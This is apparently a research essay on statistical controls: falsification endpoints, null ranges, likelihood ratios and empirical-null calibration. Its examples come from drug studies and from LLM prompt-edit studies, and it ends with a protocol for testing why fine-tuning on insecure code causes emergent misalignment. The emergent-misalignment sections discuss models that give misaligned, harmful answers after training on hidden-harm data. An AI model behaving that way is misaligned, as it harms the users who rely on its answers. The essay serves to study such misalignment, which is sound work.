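Researchers can calculate an E-value after finishing a study, but they have to set up a falsification test before they see the results. For a control to serve as a test, they need to fix a prediction, a range of results that will count as no effect, and a sample size in advance. Otherwise, if a model trained on secure code gives misaligned answers 3% of the time, they can call that noise if they believe a general trait of harmfulness causes misalignment, or an effect if they suspect that training on code does.

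### Acid-reducing drugs and pneumonia

In *Prespecified Falsification End Points* (2013), Prasad and Jena proposed that medical researchers name in advance some outcomes that a drug very probably doesn't cause, and analyse them in the same way as the main outcome. Their main example was proton pump inhibitors, which reduce stomach acid. Several studies had linked these drugs to pneumonia. A causal link is plausible because a less acidic stomach may allow more bacteria to grow. But people who take the drugs may be less healthy in ways the records don't show, or have doctors who diagnose pneumonia more readily.

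*Confounding in the association of proton pump inhibitor use* (Jena, Sun and Goldman, 2013) used 11 years of American insurance records to compare 26,436 people who had filled at least one prescription for these drugs with 28,054 who never had. The table shows the paper's adjusted diagnoses per 10,000 people in a three-month period.

| Diagnosis | Never used the drugs | Users, no prescription that quarter | Users, prescription that quarter |
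|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 61 | 68 | 111 |
| Chest pain | 282 | 336 | 597 |
| Urinary tract infection | 139 | 151 | 186 |

In quarters with a prescription for the acid reflux drugs, pneumonia was 63% more common, chest pain 78% and urinary infections 23%. Skin infections, blood clots and two kinds of arthritis were also more common. Prasad and Jena conclude that the drugs are unlikely to increase the risk of pneumonia, which is a little stronger than the data support. Chest pain is a doubtful control, since a doctor who suspects acid reflux may prescribe the drug because of it. If the bias for pneumonia was only as large as for urinary infections, an increase in pneumonia of about a third would remain (1.63/1.23 = 1.33).

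Later research hasn't settled whether proton pump inhibitors (PPIs) cause pneumonia. *PPI Use and Community-acquired Pneumonia Risks* (2016) describes a British study of 160,000 new users that attributed the link to confounding, but Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) still call the association inconclusive in *The impact of proton pump inhibitor exposure on pneumonia*.

Prasad and Jena want researchers to name the controls in advance because researchers can otherwise easily report only the ones that pass. Suppose a study is so biased that each control has an 80% chance of failing, independently of the others. Three controls named beforehand would all pass only 0.8% of the time. But a researcher who tries 15 controls has about a 60% chance of finding at least three that pass, and a paper that mentions only three passing controls will look just as convincing as one that named three in advance. Prasad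 and Jena suggest three or four controls, either named in advance or very common conditions, and a public registry that records whether a study used them.

They also recommend positive controls. A study that links the anti-clotting drug clopidogrel to seizures, for example, should be able to detect gastrointestinal bleeding, a known side effect. If it can't, something may be wrong with the choice of patients.

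### The null range and the sample size

A control can pass simply because a study is small. In *Cardiovascular risk profile in individuals initiating treatment for overactive bladder*, Vonesh, Gooch and colleagues (2018) wanted to compare the effects of two kinds of bladder drug on the heart. They first checked shingles, hepatitis C and pneumonia, three outcomes that clinical experts had chosen as unrelated to either kind of drug. They had 396 patients on the newer drug and 1,188 similar patients on the older ones.

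None of the three controls differed significantly between the groups, so all of them passed by the usual standard. But the odds ratio for hepatitis C was 1.5, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.3 to 8.2, and for shingles it was 0.7, with an interval from 0.3 to 1.7. Those intervals are compatible with no bias and with a very large one. Vonesh and colleagues decided that they couldn't tell whether there was bias, and did not go ahead with the comparison.

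A better rule is to choose a null range, such as odds ratios between 0.8 and 1.25, and count a control as passed only if its whole confidence interval falls inside that range. The control fails if the whole interval falls outside the range, and any other result is unresolved. Under this rule, a small sample makes it harder to pass instead of easier. The researcher can then calculate how much data an unbiased control needs to pass most of the time.

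The range should depend on the size of the effect the researcher wants to explain. A bias of 2 percentage points hardly matters if the main effect is 40 points, but it could account for most of a 3-point effect.

Abandoning a study because of its controls can also be a mistake, since the controls themselves may be faulty. Bots and colleagues therefore recommend publishing any negative-control analysis that leads researchers to reject a dataset or design, so that others can examine the decision.

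### How much a passed test is worth

Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, measure the strength of a result by its likelihood ratio:

LR = P(result | claim true) / P(result | claim false).

The odds of the claim after the test equal the odds before it multiplied by this ratio, so a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

The main example is software that reconstructs what a person is looking at from their brain activity. An image generator makes realistic pictures even when the brain signal contributes almost nothing, so realism is weak evidence that a reconstruction is genuine. If genuine reconstructions look realistic 95% of the time and spurious ones 90% of the time, the ratio of the two rates is only about 1.06. A stronger test is whether the reconstruction can pick out the true image from 100 candidates. A genuine one might succeed 90% of the time and a spurious one 1%, which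 gives a ratio of 90.

"Claim false" can mean several things, so Kamitani and Shirakawa advise replacing it with specific rival explanations. The next table does this for the secure-code control, using invented probabilities and three explanations that start out equally likely.

| Explanation of misalignment after insecure code | Chance of no misalignment after secure code | Probability of the explanation after seeing none |
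|---|---|---|
| Hidden harm, in any format | 95% | 49% |
| Code format alone | 5% | 3% |
| Hidden harm, but only when taught as code | 95% | 49% |

The likelihood ratio between the first two explanations is 19, so the control nearly rules out code format as a sufficient cause. The ratio between the two versions of hidden harm is 1, because the control is equally likely to pass under both. Collecting more answers from this control therefore can't distinguish them.

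The ratio also depends on sample size. If the study were so small that it had a 60% chance of missing a real effect of code format on misalignment, the ratio would fall from 19 to 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6.

So does freedom in the analysis. Let γ be the chance that one analysis gives a convincing result when the claim is false. If a researcher tries m independent analyses and reports the best, the chance becomes

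1 − (1 − γ)ᵐ.

Kamitani and Shirakawa assume a 90% chance of a convincing result when the claim is true, and a 2% chance per analysis when it is false (γ = 0.02). With a single analysis fixed in advance, a convincing result is 0.90/0.02 = 45 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. If researchers instead report the best of 20 analyses (m = 20), the chance of a convincing result under a false claim rises to 33%, and the ratio falls to about 2.7.

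When researchers have already made choices after seeing the results, they should apply the same selection process to the control. For example, Betley and colleagues picked the eight standard questions for emergent misalignment after seeing the answers. A fair control would also choose the eight most striking questions for the secure-code model, instead of reusing those chosen for the insecure-code model.

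### An empirical null from many controls

Researchers can estimate a null range from many controls instead of choosing it by judgement. Schuemie, Ryan and colleagues (2014), in *Interpreting observational studies*, did this for three common designs in drug research. They repeated published studies of two drugs, then ran the same analyses on dozens of other drugs believed not to cause the outcome. At the usual significance threshold, about 5% of these should have appeared to have an effect, but 17 of 34 did in one design and 33 of 46 did in each of the other two.

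Their remedy, called calibration, treats the bias as something that varies from one control to the next. Let yᵢ be the estimated effect for control i, on a logarithmic scale, with standard error sᵢ. The model is

yᵢ ~ N(bᵢ, sᵢ²) and bᵢ ~ N(μ, σ²),

where bᵢ is the bias in that control. The researcher finds the mean μ and the spread σ that make the observed control effects most probable. This normal distribution is the empirical null. A new estimate y with standard error s is then tested against it instead of against zero:

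z = (y − μ) / √(σ² + s²).

Suppose someone fine-tunes a model separately on 30 harmless datasets that share the format of a harmful one. For each, they calculate the logarithm of the ratio of the fine-tuned model's misalignment rate to the original model's. The average is 0.4 (a risk ratio of about 1.5) and the spread is 0.3. The harmful dataset gives 1.1 (a risk ratio of 3) with a standard error of 0.2.

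Measured against zero, the z-score is 1.1/0.2 = 5.5, which is overwhelming. Measured against the empirical null, it is

(1.1 − 0.4) / √(0.3² + 0.2²) = 0.7/0.36, or about 1.9.

The p-value is about 0.05, at the usual threshold. Subtracting the average bias alone would have left a z-score of 3.5, so the variation among the controls accounts for nearly half of the drop in the z-score. Sampling more answers wouldn't help much. Even with a standard error of zero, the z-score would be only 0.7/0.3, or 2.3, because a harmless dataset in this format sometimes has a fairly large effect.

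Only one of the two drugs Schuemie and colleagues tested still had a significant association after calibration. The antidepressant sertraline had an odds ratio of 2.2 for stomach bleeding in one design, with p < 0.001. But the average control drug in that design had an odds ratio of about 2.5, and after calibration the p-value was 0.71. The tuberculosis drug isoniazid, with an odds ratio of 4.0 for liver injury, still differed from its controls (p = 0.01). When the researchers tested each control against a null distribution fitted to the other controls, false alarms fell to 2 of 34, 5 of 46 and 3 of 46.

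Very small biases can matter in a large study. *Psychological stress documentation and subsequent risk of chronic inflammatory skin diseases* (2026) used 22 control outcomes with a typical bias of about 6%, and ten of them were significant before calibration. After calibration, none of the control outcomes were significant, and neither were any of the eight skin diseases it studied.

All this depends on the controls having the same kinds of bias as the main comparison. *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* formally requires the bias in the new estimate to be exchangeable with the biases in the controls, meaning that it could be one more draw from the same distribution. Schuemie and colleagues give the example of a study of diet, where other foods are probably good controls but the last digit of a person's zip code is not. The digit has no effect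 on health and no bias, so a set of such controls would produce a narrow null around zero and make every food look important.

Thirty harmless collections of poems would be poor controls for a study of insecure code because they are too unlike code. The controls should be harmless programs that vary in length, difficulty and programming language. Even those would not reveal a bias that affects only the harmful set, such as a difference in length between insecure and secure answers.

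Bots and colleagues warn that if the condition fails, calibrated p-values are no more reliable than ordinary ones. Calibration also makes real effects easier to miss, so they advise comparing the results with and without it. Zhang (2025), in *The Fine Art of Tolerance*, works on a version for sets where only some controls are valid.

### Paraphrases matched to the size of an edit

Researchers who edit a prompt need a nonzero baseline, because a model's answers can change even when the prompt is only reworded. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) examined studies that change one detail of a prompt, such as a patient's gender, and attribute any change in the answer to it. DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers to medical exam questions when they swapped the patient's gender, and 14.1% when they only paraphrased one sentence.

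Llama 3.1 8B changed its answers more often when a paraphrase altered more of the text. Asked whether patients could look after themselves at home, it changed 6% of its answers when the paraphrase altered 5% of the tokens, and 14% when it altered 60%. Yang and colleagues therefore had a language model write a separate paraphrase for each edit, aiming to change the same share of tokens. If swapping the gender changed one token in 58, the paraphrase would also change one, for example by replacing "somewhat" with "fairly".

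The test used 100 patient descriptions from an earlier study, four edits (swapping the gender, removing it, adding uncertain language and adding colourful language), three questions about treatment and two Llama models, giving 24 combinations of edit, question and model. In 14 of them, the edit changed the answers more than repeated sampling from the unedited prompt did. In 12 of those 14, the edit's effect was not significantly larger than that of the matched paraphrase. It was significantly larger in the other two, which both involved colourful language and the smaller model.

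Some of the 12 may still be real. The test against paraphrases used different measurements and was more demanding in other ways, as the researchers point out, so the baseline may not be the only reason so many effects dropped out. A paraphrase may also slightly change the meaning of a medical description, which would make the test too strict. The test would also miss a real effect of gender if it was about as large as the effect of rewording.

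A method that rejects 12 effects out of 14 might reject nearly everything. To rule this out, researchers need to test it on an effect it should find. Yang and colleagues gave two Qwen3 models biographies of professors and nurses and asked for each person's profession. Earlier research had documented that texts associate men with higher-status jobs, so they had good reason to expect a gender bias before running the test. They found that changing a biography from male to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, far more than chance or paraphrasing could explain.

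This result is a positive control because it shows that even a small real effect can be detected against the paraphrase baseline. (A shift of 0.5 hardly ever changed the model's final answer.) But it is an imperfect control for the medical results because it used 4,472 biographies instead of 100 patient descriptions, different models, and a test for a shift in one particular direction. In another comparison, with only 70 scenarios, describing a person as Black instead of white shifted Llama 3.1 70B's log-odds by 1.00, which was not statistically significant.

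The researchers' positive control used the same patient descriptions but was very easy. They swapped the patient's gender and asked whether the patient was male, and the two models changed their answers 87% and 96% of the time. Building a moderate effect into those 100 descriptions would better show what the medical test could have missed.

### A protocol for the insecure-code experiment

The existing controls for insecure code do not show whether hidden harm would have the same effect in another format. Written instructions are a better comparison than a prose description of a program, because a user can follow them and end up with the same security hole.

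Suppose 6,000 users ask for help with tasks such as sharing a folder with colleagues. A researcher prepares four versions of each answer, with a matching request:

| | Python program | Written instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden security hole | The program lets anyone read the folder and the assistant doesn't mention it | The steps let anyone read the folder and the assistant doesn't mention it |
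| No security hole | The program admits only the colleagues | The steps admit only the colleagues |

Within each format, the harmful and harmless answers should differ in length by no more than a few tokens. People who don't know the study's purpose should check a sample to confirm that the hole is present in both harmful versions and equally well hidden.

The test uses the 48 questions that earlier researchers fixed in advance. Each question appears in two layouts, as plain conversation and inside an unfinished Python template like those in the training data. The researcher compares every trained model with the original model on the same questions in the same layout, so any effect the template has on the original model cancels out.

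There are at least five explanations to separate. The table gives the layouts in which each predicts a rise in misalignment.

| Explanation | Insecure program | Secure program | Harmful instructions | Sound instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden harm, in any format | Both | Neither | Both | Neither |
| Code format alone | Both | Both | Neither | Neither |
| Hidden harm, only when taught as code | Both | Neither | Neither | Neither |
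| Hidden harm, shown only when test and training layouts match | Template | Neither | Plain | Neither |
| Fine-tuning of any kind | Both | Both | Both | Both |

For GPT-4o, the results for both kinds of program are already known, so only the columns for written instructions would contain real predictions.

The next step is to set the null range and the number of training runs. GPT-4o's misalignment rate on the 48 questions was about 6%, so a null range of −2 to +2 percentage points would treat an effect up to a third that size as absent. A rise counts only if the whole 95% confidence interval is above 2 points, and "neither" requires the whole interval to be inside the null range for both layouts.

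The unit of analysis has to be the trained model rather than the single answer. Suppose a pilot study finds that rates vary between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points. With 16 runs per training set, the interval extends about 1.1 points either side of the estimate, and a true zero would pass about 92% of the time. But the first explanation predicts four zeros, and all four would pass only about 72% of the time if they were independent. With 25 runs, each true zero would pass more than 99% of the time.

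That means training 100 models, probably very large ones. A researcher who can't afford this could widen the null range, but should do so before seeing any results and accept that smaller effects will go undetected. The researcher should also fix the judge model, its thresholds, the number of answers and the rule for excluding failed runs, and publish the plan with a date.

Two positive controls must succeed before any comparison of explanations. First, training on the insecure programs must produce misalignment in at least one layout, since otherwise there is nothing to explain. Second, the models trained on harmful instructions must have learned to give such instructions when asked for help with similar tasks. If they haven't, the absence of broader misalignment would not be evidence about formats.

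If both harmful sets raise misalignment in both layouts and neither harmless set does, hidden harm meets the definition of a deep cause for this change of surface. The conclusion would cover security holes in programs and in written instructions, but not bad medical advice or harm that the assistant admits to.

If only the insecure programs raise it, hidden harm may generalize only when taught as code, or rewriting the programs as instructions may have lost something that mattered. Because of the second possibility, a rise after the harmful instructions would be stronger evidence than no rise. Suppose the chance of a rise is 70% if hidden harm generalizes in any format, allowing for imperfect rewriting, and 5% if it generalizes only as code. A rise would then favour the any-format explanation by a factor of 14, but no rise would favour the code-only explanation by a factor of only 0.95/0.30,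 or about 3. Before giving up on a deep cause, the researcher should have someone else rewrite the programs independently and repeat the test with the new instructions.

If each harmful set raises misalignment only in its own layout, the content matters and the layout determines whether its effect appears. A safety test in plain conversation would then miss the misalignment in models trained on programs. But *any* long template might bring it out in those models, so the researcher should also try a template of equal length that is unrelated to code, such as a booking form, which serves the same purpose as a matched paraphrase.

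If the rise appears after both kinds of program but neither kind of instructions, that would mean hidden harm isn't necessary and something the programs share is enough to cause it. A rise after all four would suggest that this kind of fine-tuning weakens the model's good behaviour in general. The harmful sets might still add to the rise, which the researcher could check by comparing models trained on them with models trained on the harmless sets, instead of with the original model.

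Real results may well be mixed. GPT-4o's misalignment after training on insecure code was substantial on plain questions and much higher on questions framed as coding tasks, which fits neither the first row nor the fourth exactly. The plan should also include the size of the difference between layouts, with its own null range. If the harmful sets raise misalignment in both layouts but more in the matching one, the researcher can report how much of the effect remains when the layout changes. If the results show a pattern that none of the explanations predicts, such as a rise after sound instructions alone, the researcher needs new predictions and new training runs, because an explanation devised to fit the old runs hasn't yet been tested.
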